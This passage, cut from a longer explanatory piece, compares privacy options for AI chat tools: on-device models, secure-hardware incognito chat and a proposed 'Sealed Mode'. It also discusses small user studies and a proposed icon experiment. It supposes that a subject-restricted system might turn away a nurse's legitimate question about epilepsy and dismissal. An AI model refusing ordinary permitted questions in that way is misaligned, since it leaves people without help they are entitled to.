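| Model on the user's device | Anyone who can unlock the device | Weaker answers | Tests of models, not users |
| Secure hardware, as in Incognito Chat | Nobody else, if it works as designed | More refusals, no images at launch, no record to return to | Security audits, and public use |
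| Sealed Mode | A few staff, in defined cases | A narrow range of subjects | None, as it is only a proposal |

The user studies involved 25 people in all, none of them using their own account. They also suggest that options work better when they need less attention. The students masked details when it took one click, and few of Xu's participants looked for a settings page. Secure hardware protects people whether or not they understand it, but Sealed Mode would require them to sort their questions by subject. The nurse's question about epilepsy and night shifts fits Sealed Mode, but the system might turn away a question about whether a hospital can dismiss someone for having epilepsy, and the nurse would probably ask it in an ordinary chat instead.

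None of these studies tested the simplest correction, printing the retention period under the incognito icon. Researchers could test it by running the invented icon experiment on real volunteers. If 200 people saw the icon alone and 200 saw it with the extra line, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points. Paying each person $4 would cost $1,600.
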